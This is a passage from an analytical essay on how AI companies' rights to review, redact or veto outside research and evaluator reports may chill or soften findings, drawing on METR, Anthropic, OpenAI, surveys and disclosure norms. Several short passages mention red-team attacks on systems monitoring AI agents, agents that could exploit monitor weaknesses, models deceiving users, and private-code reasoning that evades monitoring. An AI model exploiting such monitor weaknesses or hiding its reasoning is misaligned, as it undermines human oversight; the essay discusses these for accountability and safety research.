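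There is no evidence that Meta made the changes to influence the study, and the disputed election gave it an obvious reason to make them. But Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company could improve its algorithm while researchers are studying it and reverse the improvement later. The academics had preregistered their plans, but Meta had not registered its changes to the product. An AI company could create the same problem by updating a chatbot during a study of its users.

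Bagchi's team had a data-sharing agreement with Meta, but the company did not oversee or review their paper. They could check the earlier result because Meta had released a second dataset for other purposes. As of September 2024, Meta had not updated that dataset since 2022.

### Money without private data

Researchers who need only money can often get it on looser terms. In September 2026, OpenAI offered $5 million for studies of how AI affects teenagers aged 13 to 17, with up to $1 million per project. The topics include friendship, emotional wellbeing and the relationship between AI and human connection. Strauss and colleagues found that almost nobody at the companies had published on similar subjects.

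OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) gives the company no right to review papers. Researchers must send OpenAI an interim update early in 2027, with early findings where appropriate, and a final report. OpenAI strongly encourages them to publish but does not require it. One selection criterion is whether readers could trust a project's results, including any that reflect badly on AI companies. A grant agreement may add terms.

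These grants leave researchers to find their own participants and collect their own data, so OpenAI would have little confidential information to protect. The company still has considerable influence over which studies get done. A panel of its own experts and advisers chooses the projects, may prefer research on ChatGPT, and considers how well the work fits with OpenAI's internal research. Because publication is optional, a researcher with an awkward result could send it to OpenAI and never publish it. The company would then know something about teenagers' safety that parents did not, even though it had not stopped anyone from publishing.

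The free credits described earlier carry even fewer obligations, and OpenAI requires no report. It gives priority to early-career researchers with little money. Safety researchers face a greater risk than economists of having their accounts suspended by mistake, because their tests can resemble misuse. If that happens, they have to appeal through OpenAI's help centre.

Early access to unreleased models falls in between. When OpenAI invited safety researchers to try o3-mini, it added no publication clause to its ordinary business terms and did not require feedback. But it reserved the right to read their prompts and the model's answers to enforce the rules, so it could see what a researcher had found before the researcher wrote anything down.

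| Arrangement | What researchers receive | What they must show the company | Publication terms made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange | Grant, stipend and private usage data | Interim findings | Coordinated with OpenAI, no deadline |
| Facebook's research contract | Private data | Findings, and a draft 30 days ahead | Facebook can remove confidential and personal information |
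| OpenAI's teen development grants | Up to $1 million | An interim update and a final report | Encouraged but optional |
| OpenAI's researcher credits | Up to $1,000 of model use | Nothing routinely | No approval step |

### The companies' own researchers

Company employees often write papers with academics, and they also review academics' work. The OpenAI team that runs the Exchange has had its own dispute about publication.

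Tom Cunningham, an economist on that team, left OpenAI in September 2025. WIRED reported in December that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarised the WIRED article, reported that at least one other member of the team had also left. Anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on harms such as job losses and preferred to promote favourable results. One of these was a finding that AI saved its users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

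OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said that the company had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024, and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should discuss hard subjects, but that because it had put AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". That could mean solving problems as well as describing them, but an economist with a discouraging result might also take it to mean that the result could not be published without a proposed solution.

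The WIRED report is worrying but hard to weigh, because it relied largely on unnamed sources and neither eWeek nor Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* identifies a particular paper that OpenAI refused to publish. Gizmodo also repeats a report that Chatterji answered to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who made his name in political damage control. If that is still the arrangement, academics in the Exchange are sharing their interim findings with a team that reports to the executive responsible for the company's political interests.

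OpenAI has since published some bad news about jobs. Its economists estimated that 18% of jobs face a high near-term risk from AI, according to National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs*. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, OpenAI warned against overstating immediate disruption or understating the long-run impact, and promised to share its data on economic changes widely. These publications are evidence against the claim that OpenAI hides all discouraging findings about work, but they don't rule out the milder charge that favorable findings are easier to publish.

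Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, gave publication limits as one of several reasons for leaving in October 2024. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that so many people reviewed the company's output from so many angles that he struggled to publish on everything he cared about. He considered some limits reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules, but wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much." His other reasons included wanting to be less biased and thinking he had finished much of what he had come to do.

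Brundage described ordinary delays, in which each reviewer may have a sensible concern and the author eventually runs out of time. He did not accuse anyone of burying a finding. An academic whose co-author works at the company could face the same delays, even if the academic's own contract has a 30-day limit.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had also tightened its publication rules. Current and former researchers described tougher vetting and a six-month delay for papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic. One employee said DeepMind had stopped a paper that compared Google's Gemini model unfavourably with its rivals. The employee said it had also stopped a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT, because publishing it might look like an attack on a competitor. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers about security vulnerabilities.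 Six months is a reasonable delay to protect a commercial lead, but if a paper describes a flaw in a model already in use, users would go a long time without a warning.

### Pressure on think tanks

Think tanks often write about AI companies without using their data, so a company may have no contract through which to object, though it can still complain to the author. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was also on OpenAI's board when she co-wrote a paper in October 2023 on how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. The paper compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with its rival Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of Claude.

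OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reprimanded Toner over the paper. The New York Times reported that Altman thought the paper could harm OpenAI while the FTC was investigating the company, and that Toner defended it as academic work. The board dismissed Altman that November. He returned within days, and Toner left the board. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, cites the reprimand as an earlier case of someone at OpenAI having trouble over research they wanted to publish.

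Altman's complaint was understandable, because outsiders might give extra weight to a board member's criticism of her own company, and most chief executives would be annoyed to read it in public. But as a board member of OpenAI's non-profit parent, Toner had a duty to its mission of making AI benefit humanity, not just to the company's reputation. The paper stayed public despite Altman's objection. A junior researcher at a think tank that relied on OpenAI's money would have had more reason to give in to such an objection.

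When Brundage left OpenAI to work on AI policy in the non-profit sector, the company offered him funding, computing credits and early access to its models. He had not decided whether to accept, and worried that doing so "may compromise the reality and/or perception of independence", even though the offer, as he described it, gave OpenAI no right to review his work.

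## How a review right can change findings without being used

Brundage's worry about accepting OpenAI's support applied even if nobody at the company ever objected to his work. A researcher who expects an objection may drop or soften a finding before the company sees it, without being told to, which is known as a chilling effect.

An unused review right therefore doesn't prove that the right had no effect on the findings. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), Anthropic could veto METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the authors made only minor changes after hearing its comments, none to their conclusions. Anthropic may have found nothing worth blocking, but the authors might also have softened their writing because they knew about the veto. Nothing suggests that they did,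 but outsiders would have seen no redactions in either case.

### The argument for a chilling effect

Researchers need continued access to a company's models or data, and the company can end that access. They can also foresee which findings will displease the company, so some of them will avoid or soften those findings.

Continued access matters most to evaluators, because companies release new models every few months and a report on an old one soon loses its value. An economist with a single dataset has less to lose and can move to another subject once the paper is out. METR has acknowledged that its work relies on good relationships with the companies. It could survive a break with one of them, because it takes no money from AI companies and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But it plans to spend some of that money on risk assessments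 and incident investigations, which would be much weaker without the companies' cooperation.

Technology companies have ended or restricted access before. *The Accountability Paradox* (2025) describes how X and Reddit began charging for data that researchers had used, TikTok opened its data only selectively, and Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how posts spread. These companies restricted researchers in general, so the cases do not show that a company would punish one team for one finding. An AI company would also have a reason not to expel a well-known evaluator, because journalists would ask what the evaluator had found. Anthropic has strengthened that reason in its own case. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR "employee-like access", and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported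 that the six evaluators could publish their conclusions without a veto.

A company can become less cooperative with an evaluator such as METR without cutting it off. It can answer questions slowly or offer its next model to a different evaluator, and METR would struggle to prove that either was a punishment. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer give its reasons whenever it refuses an evaluator's request for information, which would at least make such punishment easier to spot.

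Researchers can guess without inside knowledge that a company would dislike a headline calling its model dangerous, and they can learn more about its preferences from its comments on earlier drafts. But companies sometimes welcome bad news, especially about a problem they can fix. In March 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A finding that a company has misled the public would probably be less welcome, because the company couldn't fix the problem with a patch. If researchers think a company is more sensitive to criticism than it is, they will hold back findings that it would have accepted.

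The best evidence that researchers hold back comes from a dispute in which nobody lost funding. In July 2003 a member of the US Congress tried to cancel five National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants, four of them for studies of sexual behaviour, and failed by two votes. That October a congressional staffer sent the NIH, apparently by mistake, a list of more than 250 grants, mostly for research on sex and drug use. The NIH reviewed and defended every study.

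For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), Kempner surveyed the researchers three years later, and 82 of the 162 replied. Of those, 51% had removed words such as "gay" or "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of later grant applications. One explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Another change went beyond wording for 24%, with 7% reframing studies to make them less politically sensitive and 17% dropping studies or choosing not to renew them. About 10% were proud to be on the list, but even researchers who said the attack had strengthened their commitment censored themselves to some extent.

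The researchers in Kempner's survey feared politicians rather than a company, and softening a grant application is less serious than softening a result. Half of them did not reply, and the survey had no comparison group of scientists whom the politicians had left alone. Still, about a quarter of those who replied changed what they studied, although the NIH had stood by its researchers throughout.

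Evaluators also have a strong reason to resist this kind of pressure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that auditors' reputations depend almost entirely on the quality and integrity of their work. An evaluator caught hiding a danger could lose the trust of its donors and every other company.

METR has also published plenty of criticism. In its May review of Anthropic's February report, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the company's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, although other evidence persuaded it that the risk was very low. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Anthropic continued to work with METR, which tested Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's September release, and by October METR's staff had employee-like access. This is good evidence that evaluators can criticise a company they depend on, but it does not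 show how many other criticisms they considered and left out.

### When a researcher drops a finding

A simple rule describes the choice. A researcher drops a finding when the expected cost of an objection exceeds the value of publishing:

probability of an objection × cost of an objection > value of publishing

"Value" here means value to the researcher, including professional pride and a wish to warn people. The value to the public may be much larger.

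Suppose evaluators make 100 findings in a year and gain 10 points from publishing each one. They would lose 100 points from an objection, mostly because of lost access.

| Findings | Chance of an objection | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 welcome or neutral | 0% | 0 | Publish |
| 10 slightly embarrassing | 2% | 2 | Publish |
| 10 embarrassing | 20% | 20 | Drop |
| 10 damaging | 50% | 50 | Drop |

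The company receives 80 drafts. The probability that it objects to none of them is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, in which case it could truthfully say that it had never blocked a paper. But the evaluators have dropped 20 of the 30 unwelcome findings for fear of objections. If they had submitted all 100 findings, the company would have objected to only about seven, roughly a third of the number they dropped.

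The result depends equally on how much evaluators value publishing a finding and how much an objection would hurt them. An evaluator who found signs that a model could help cause a catastrophe might value publication at 1,000 points, and would publish even if an objection were certain. Under this rule, researchers mostly drop findings of middling importance, such as a weakness they suspect but cannot prove. If the company could not end the evaluators' access, they might lose only 15 points from an objection, and would publish all 30 unwelcome findings.

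Researchers can also soften a finding instead of dropping it. Suppose publishing a finding earns a researcher 10 points and an objection loses them 100. If changing "dangerous" to "worth monitoring" keeps 7 of the 10 points but cuts the chance of an objection from 20% to 2%, the softened version is worth 7 − 2 = 5 points on average, compared with 10 − 20 = −10 for the original and zero for publishing nothing. Softening is probably more common than dropping for this reason, and it is harder to detect because a report still appears.

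### What softened reports do to a reader

Suppose that 30 of every 100 models have a serious problem. An evaluator's test catches 80% of these problems and never raises a false alarm, so it finds 24 and misses 6. If evaluators report everything they find, they will publish 76 reassuring reports, on the 70 sound models and the 6 whose problems they missed. A reader who sees a reassuring report can lower the chance of a serious problem from 30% to about 8%:

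6 ÷ (6 + 70) ≈ 8%

Now suppose that evaluators soften half of the problems they detect until the reports sound reassuring. Another 12 models with serious problems get reassuring reports, and the chance rises to about 20%:

(6 + 12) ÷ (6 + 12 + 70) ≈ 20%

A reader who does not know about the softening will still believe the 8% figure. A reader who wrongly suspects softening will make the opposite mistake of trusting an honest evaluator's reassuring result too little. Alarming reports remain reliable in both cases, because nobody in this example invents problems.

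Silent exits affect readers differently. Suppose evaluators soften nothing, but companies quietly withdraw from half of the studies that find a problem, so twelve reports never appear. The 76 reassuring reports are unchanged, and their readers can still rely on the 8% figure. Someone who knew that one of the missing studies had been under way could infer from its absence that it had probably found a problem. They would always be right in this example, though real companies also leave studies for innocent reasons. Someone who had never heard of the study would treat the model as untested and leave the chance of a problem at about 30%.

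### What scientists say about pressure

Few medical researchers report direct requests from companies to hide results. Science News' *Industry attempts to influence medical care* describes a survey of researchers at the 33 American universities with the most biomedical and clinical research funding. According to UVA Health, 231 of the respondents had industry funding. Sponsors had asked 13% of them to delay publication, nearly 8% to tailor presentations to favour a product, 7% to keep their research secret and 4% to withhold results.

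Such requests were considerably more common among the 80 respondents who relied most on industry support. Dependence may have made those researchers easier to pressure. But companies also preferred to approach senior researchers who published a lot, and those researchers would probably attract more industry money anyway.

Surveys that count sponsors' requests for changes miss the researchers who never gave a sponsor a reason to ask. Brian Martinson and colleagues anonymously surveyed NIH-funded scientists about whether they had given in to pressure. Of the 3,247 who replied, 15.5% said they had changed a study's design, methods or results under pressure from a funding source, according to a news article reposted by the campaign site GMWatch. That figure combines altered results, which are serious, with design changes that may have been harmless.

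Government funders press researchers too. McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021), in *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, asked researchers about one published trial each, on subjects such as diet, exercise and smoking. Of the 98 who answered, 18 reported at least one attempt by a funder to suppress or change the findings. Most of these had government money, and none had industry funding. Only half of those surveyed replied, so the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 59%. The survey also excluded unpublished trials, so it missed any that a funder had stopped completely.

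Employees may face more pressure than academics. McCrabb and colleagues cite a survey of Australian ecologists in which 34% of those in government and 30% of those in industry reported suppression, compared with 5% at universities.

Fear may affect what researchers say in public more than what they write in papers. In Bright Line Watch's *Threats to democracy and academic freedom after Trump’s second first 100 days*, 20% of American faculty said they censored themselves in research and publications, and 55% said they did when speaking publicly outside their academic work. Most blamed politics. An evaluator under similar pressure from a company might publish a fair report but avoid answering a reporter bluntly.

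No published survey seems to have asked AI researchers whether they have dropped a finding because they feared losing access. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the pace and effects of AI progress. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI.

The closest evidence comes from people who study technology companies from outside. *The State of Independent Technology Research 2025* (2025) draws on the experiences of members of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigns for them. Among respondents, 60% had trouble getting essential data and 85% called funding their biggest challenge. These problems would make a researcher more dependent on companies, but the figures are not evidence that anyone softened a result.

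*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) describes a chilling effect among AI researchers. It warns that they delay or limit safety work because companies might suspend their accounts, and that some are overcautious about publishing because they are unsure what they may disclose. This account relies on informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

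### Is access-dependent evaluation a real check?

Some critics think that an evaluator whose access a company can revoke is not independent at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges replied that a bank cannot send its supervisors away, but METR's staff know that Anthropic can remove them if they "don't play nice".

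Gyges considers other weaknesses more serious. METR has admitted that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR had about 35 staff, while Anthropic had thousands. The free model use that METR accepts could be worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. The money came through another organisation's programme, and Gyges admits having no proof that Coefficient Giving intended it for METR.

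METR has some protection against these pressures. It refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies, and its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. These rules address financial ties better than friendships, and they cannot stop a company from ending METR's access. Anthropic's criteria for independence require that evaluators not depend on the company financially or operationally, but a team that works with a company's systems and staff must depend on it operationally, at least in the ordinary sense of the word.

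Some of METR's critics suspect it of the opposite bias. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that critics have attacked evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on catastrophic AI risks. Those ties would be more likely to make an evaluator exaggerate a danger than hide it. The two pressures might partly cancel out, but nobody has measured either.

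Anthropic can also turn to other evaluators. It works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and in October it was in early talks with several more organisations. One reader commented under METR's summary of its four-company pilot that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This is probably true of METR and Anthropic, though less so after Anthropic's public promise, because replacing METR soon after a critical report would look terrible.

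Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's powers, but "no meaningful check" is too strong if it means that readers learn nothing from METR's reports. In the example above, evaluators softened half of the problems they found, yet a reassuring report still lowered the chance of a serious problem from 30% to 20%, and readers could fully trust an alarming one. In practice, METR has also found vulnerabilities that the companies' own staff had missed. Its reassurances deserve less weight than those of an evaluator the company could not remove, but nobody knows how much less.

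### Telling fear from ordinary caution

Scientists leave out findings for many reasons unrelated to a sponsor. American Scientist's *Sharing in Science* reports a survey in which about 30% of academic scientists had withheld results from other academics before publication at least once in three years. Of these, 67% said protecting their own ability to publish was a very important reason, and 21% said the same of honouring agreements with industry sponsors. Careful evaluators also cut claims they cannot support.

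A cautious researcher should demand the same evidence for claims that flatter the company as for claims that embarrass it, while a frightened one will demand more for the embarrassing claims. Someone with access to METR's drafts could test for this by listing every claim its staff cut or kept, then asking outside experts to rate the evidence for each without knowing which company it concerned. If the embarrassing claims METR cut had better support than the flattering ones it kept, fear would be a more likely explanation than caution.

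Another test would be to have researchers who rely on a company for access and researchers who do not run the same tests on the same released model. If the dependent group regularly described identical results more mildly, ordinary caution would not easily explain the difference. Comparing METR's reports from before and after Anthropic gave up its veto would be less useful, because METR also gained much more access at about the same time.

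Researchers could anonymously survey evaluators about the last unfavourable finding they left out of a report, and whether they omitted it because of weak evidence, lack of space or the company's likely reaction. Some evaluators would not answer honestly, and others might not know their own reasons.

Outsiders could do some of this checking if evaluators published more of their evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this would make it much harder for AI companies to get away with hiring "overly-friendly evaluators", because other scientists could check an evaluator's conclusions against the data. Cotra works at METR, whose November assessment of Anthropic fell short of this standard because of the company's redactions.

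## Good reasons for company review, and how far they reach

AI companies have several good reasons to read outside work before publication. Even Cotra, who wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as they can, accepts that they must leave some out. But most of the companies' reasons justify much less than a right to block publication.

The industry's own stated needs are fairly modest. In *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says outside assessors should receive only the minimum information they need, sign confidentiality agreements and follow strict rules for handling data. The Forum also lists independence of judgement among the features of a good assessment, and does not ask for a right to approve what assessors publish. But it was describing its members' general practices without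 making promises on their behalf. That same month, OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report on GPT-5.

### Secrets, privacy and mistakes

A rival who learns how a company trains its models can copy the method without paying for the research behind it. An evaluator might give away a company's secrets by accident, for example by printing in an appendix the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. Charnock and colleagues point out that a reader can use these probabilities to work out details of the model's size and design. The company's engineers are more likely than the evaluator to notice this, which is a good reason to let them read the draft. The narrowest right that would protect the secret is a right to redact, by a deadline, only confidential information the company supplied and anything that would let a reader reconstruct it.

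Companies also have reason to worry about leaks. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at its expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

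Handling confidential information carefully helps prevent theft, whereas reviewing a paper before publication does not. METR limits who knows about an unreleased model and has new staff practise deflecting sensitive questions in mock conversations. It also warns them against confirming that they lack access to something, because a listener could work out by elimination what they do have access to. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, records of who opened which files, and reading rooms on the company's premises. None of these measures gives the company any power over an evaluator's conclusions.

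Charnock and colleagues also list reputational damage as a risk of wider access, because a model's worrying behaviour could become public. That would hurt the company, but it is a different kind of harm from the theft of a model. If a contract lets a company redact whatever might harm it, the company can redact any unfavourable finding.

To protect users' privacy, a company needs the right to redact records that could identify someone. Deleting names may not be enough. If a paper reports 40 cases in a county and 37 across all but one of its towns, readers can work out that the remaining town had three. The company may therefore need to check the tables as well as the quotations, but it has no privacy reason to change the paper's conclusions.

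Companies can also catch mistakes. The Forum notes that a small change in a prompt's wording, or in the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, can change a test result. The company's staff may recognise such a problem immediately. The right to comment is enough to fix such mistakes, because the company can explain the error and the authors can correct it. If they refuse, the company can publish a reply and let readers judge. In its four-company pilot, METR gave the companies one week with the draft and made minor corrections, so even a short comment period can be useful.

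### How security researchers handle delay

If a researcher found a security flaw in a piece of software and published it immediately, attackers would learn how to exploit it before anyone could fix it. But if the researcher tells only the software's maker, the maker may leave the flaw unfixed for years, and attackers may find it on their own.

Security researchers usually deal with this through coordinated disclosure. They report the flaw privately, give the maker a deadline, and publish after the deadline whether or not a fix exists. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and software makers handle such reports, normally allows 45 days. Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws, allows 90. If the maker fixes the flaw in that time, Project Zero publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. If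 attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the maker usually gets only seven days.

Suppose a researcher reports a flaw on 1 March under Project Zero's rules. Project Zero publishes the details on 31 May if the maker fixes the flaw on 1 May, and on 30 May if the maker does nothing, so the maker can't delay publication by ignoring the report. In 2025 Project Zero also began announcing, about a week after each report, which product had a flaw and when the deadline would expire. Users therefore know that Project Zero is holding back a finding, but not yet what it is.

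The researcher sets the publication date in advance and needs nobody's permission to publish, so this delay does not become suppression. Security researchers often find flaws in software they have bought or downloaded, so they can publish even if the maker objects. An evaluator working inside an AI company has that freedom only if the contract grants it. A 90-day deadline would do little to prevent suppression if the company could still refuse publication afterward.

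Some AI flaws fit this approach well. When METR found weaknesses in the systems that monitor AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies could patch them before attackers, or the agents themselves, learned the details. A model's tendency to deceive its users may take much longer to fix. A publication deadline still helps, because customers who know about the problem can stop using the model for sensitive work.

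Many findings about harm give attackers nothing to exploit, so they don't justify a security delay at all. In the invented study from earlier, a chatbot gave dangerous advice in 12% of long conversations. The company's reasons for review would affect that paper as follows:

| Reason | Narrowest right | What could change in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Redaction of the secret | A description of the chatbot's design comes out |
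| Users' privacy | Redaction of identifying records | Quotations and very small counts come out |
| Errors | Comment | The authors recount any duplicate conversations |
| An unfixed security flaw | Delay with an end date | A prompt that defeats the safeguards waits for a fix or the deadline |

The 12% figure survives in every row, unless the company's comments show that the authors miscounted.

### Findings that stay dangerous

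Some details would be dangerous to publish even after a deadline. If an evaluator found that a model could explain a new way to make a biological weapon, the company could fix the model, but the method would still work for anyone who read it in the paper.

Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues stress in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that researchers can publish withheld information later but can't take back what they have published. This is a good argument for caution when the danger is unclear. But waiting can also do permanent harm, because a later warning can't help people who have already relied on an unsafe model.

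The evaluator in this example has found a weapon recipe and learned that a model can supply one. The company can justify redacting the recipe permanently, but the same argument doesn't justify hiding the fact that its model gives this kind of help. The public needs to know that fact, and it would teach an attacker much less than the recipe would. According to Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, a company that learns its model can explain new routes to biological weapons must tell biosecurity experts and government officials immediately. The case for keeping the recipe out of a journal therefore doesn't justify keeping it from everyone outside the company.

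### When the danger is the trade secret

Separating safety warnings from trade secrets is harder when the same fact is both. For its four-company pilot, METR asked whether any of the companies' models had a design that let them reason in a private code instead of English. Such a design would make it much harder for people to monitor a model's thinking. All four companies said no, according to Cotra's *total research transparency would be nice* (2026). If one had said yes, that might have been the most important safety finding in the report, but rivals would also have learned that a leading company thought the design worth using.

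The argument for secrecy in such cases is about safety as well as profit. Wasil and colleagues argue that when research spreads freely, more developers can build the most powerful systems, and the least careful of them may be the most likely to release one. In their hypothetical example, 20 major developers are all within about three months of the leader, and each feels more pressure to cut safety work than if there were only a few. Secrecy could therefore give careful companies more time.

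Wasil and colleagues concede that secrecy may stop outside researchers from finding flaws, and that their argument depends on the leading companies being relatively responsible. They also wrote mainly about what AI companies should publish from their own research. A paper on how to build a better model helps rivals more directly than an evaluator's report on what went wrong with a model.

Anthropic gave a similar reason for its November redactions, saying that the information could accelerate other developers. Anthropic may well have been sincere, but a company that cared only about its commercial lead would have cut much the same material. The reason also has no obvious limit. METR's main conclusion, about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, might itself encourage rivals to automate more of their research. Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion, so it did not apply the reason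 as broadly as it could have.

Cotra counts the same fact, that AI companies learn from each other's publications, as a reason to publish more. Companies that want to agree on safety standards must know what the others are doing in enough detail to try it on their own systems. Private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially difficult, so their researchers rely on public papers and risk reports, which seldom contain enough detail.

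Publishing the evidence would also bring in scientists from outside the industry. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have less to gain from rapid progress, so Cotra expects them to weigh safety against speed differently. The third benefit, mentioned earlier, is that outsiders could judge the evaluators.

Cotra concedes that evaluators don't have time to publish everything and must accept some redactions to protect companies' intellectual property. METR's August report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, had an appendix on methods but left out the prompts and code. Readers must also trust that the evaluators aren't lying about what they saw, but Cotra doesn't want them to have to trust the evaluators' scientific judgement as well.

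Cotra had conceded more in July, when discussing a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to make almost all AI research public while protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and customers' data. Cotra liked the idea but admitted that it would essentially wipe out very valuable intellectual property and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China. A more limited system relying on outside auditors seemed more likely.

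Confidentiality had also made METR's own work worse. Cotra describes having to justify in advance why each piece of information METR wanted to publish was relevant to risk, which left little room to discover unexpected problems. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the evidence. When they could talk to more of their peers, they heard new considerations. A company's restrictions can therefore weaken a report even if the company removes nothing important from the final text.

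Cotra's argument is strongest for safety methods. If a company explains how it monitors its AI agents, its rivals can become safer without necessarily progressing faster. Secrecy is easiest to justify for instructions on how to train a more capable model. Measurements of how fast a company is progressing fall in between. Publishing a range instead of an exact figure would often warn the public while giving rivals less help. However, METR's experience at Anthropic suggests companies may want to hide more than the exact figures.

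An outside reviewer can check whether a claimed secret deserves protection. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria. METR could not restore what Anthropic had removed, but readers did not have to rely only on the company's word that the redactions were reasonable. Some secrets also lose their value as rivals catch up, so a company could agree to publish redacted measurements after a year or two. That would be too late to affect the decision to release a model, but it would let other scientists check whether the evaluator had been right.

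### Would stricter terms end access?

Companies mostly give evaluators access voluntarily, so an evaluator who demands complete freedom to publish may be refused access and have nothing to publish. Because of this risk, METR let companies leave its pilot without public disclosure.

The best test of whether limiting a company's control over publication reduces access would be to ask the same company for the same access under stricter and looser limits and record what it agreed to. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. If a company refused or ended an assessment because of the publication terms, that would be evidence that strict limits reduce access. Evidence against this would be a company giving up control over publication while granting at least as much access as before.

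METR's pilot is evidence of the second kind. All four companies took part without an approval right. According to METR, it had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations, which suggests that evaluators don't always have to give up one to get the other. But the companies kept the right to redact, and the public might not know if another company had refused these terms. METR also lists Amazon among the companies it has worked with on pilot risk assessments.

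Anthropic's case is closer to a comparison within one company. Boero reported that Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's conclusions at about the same time as it gave METR much more access. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, despite SecureBio's ban on redacting unfavourable findings. Both examples show that a company can accept less control and still give outsiders access. They don't prove that stricter terms have no effect on access, since Anthropic might have offered even more in return for a veto.

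Companies can also benefit from an independent report. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it relies on evaluators to share evidence and conclusions. This works only if readers believe the evaluators, and they have less reason to if the company could have blocked the report. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in outside evaluation over five years. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also expanding its work with evaluators, amid continuing doubts about their independence.

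More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders proposed stricter terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September. They accepted that companies need some redactions, but only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. They also wanted a time limit on the redaction process. METR's terms at Anthropic that autumn were less strict, because the company could redact any non-public information.

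Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI had no approval right in the pilot but had one over METR's later report on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may guard information about a new model more closely, or METR may not have insisted on publishing without approval. Anthropic's decision not to submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute shows that a company can decline to work with an evaluator, but it doesn't show that publication terms were the reason.

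On this evidence, evaluators would probably lose some access if they demanded to publish everything, but probably not much if they demanded an end to approval rights. The greater risk may be that companies choose less demanding evaluators. Drug companies kept funding research at medical schools that refused to give them approval rights, but commercial research firms were taking a growing share of the trials.

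## Trial registration and journal rules, and whether AI research could copy them

By 2000, commercial research firms were receiving 60% of drug companies' research grants in the United States, so a medical school that refused a sponsor's terms could easily lose the trial. Medical journals were in a stronger position because companies wanted their trials in respected journals, partly to help sell the drugs, and a small group of editors could set the same conditions for everyone.

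### What the journal editors demanded

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members included the editors of the New England Journal of Medicine, JAMA and The Lancet, first published *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability* in 2001. The editors said they would not review or publish articles on studies whose terms gave the sponsor sole control of the data or let it withhold publication. They accepted that a sponsor could delay publication for a fixed period, such as 30 to 60 days, to review the manuscript and file patents.

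Authors also had to describe the sponsor's role in designing the study, analysing the data, writing the report and deciding to submit it. Many of the editors planned to ask the responsible author to sign a statement that he or she had access to the data and controlled the decision to publish.

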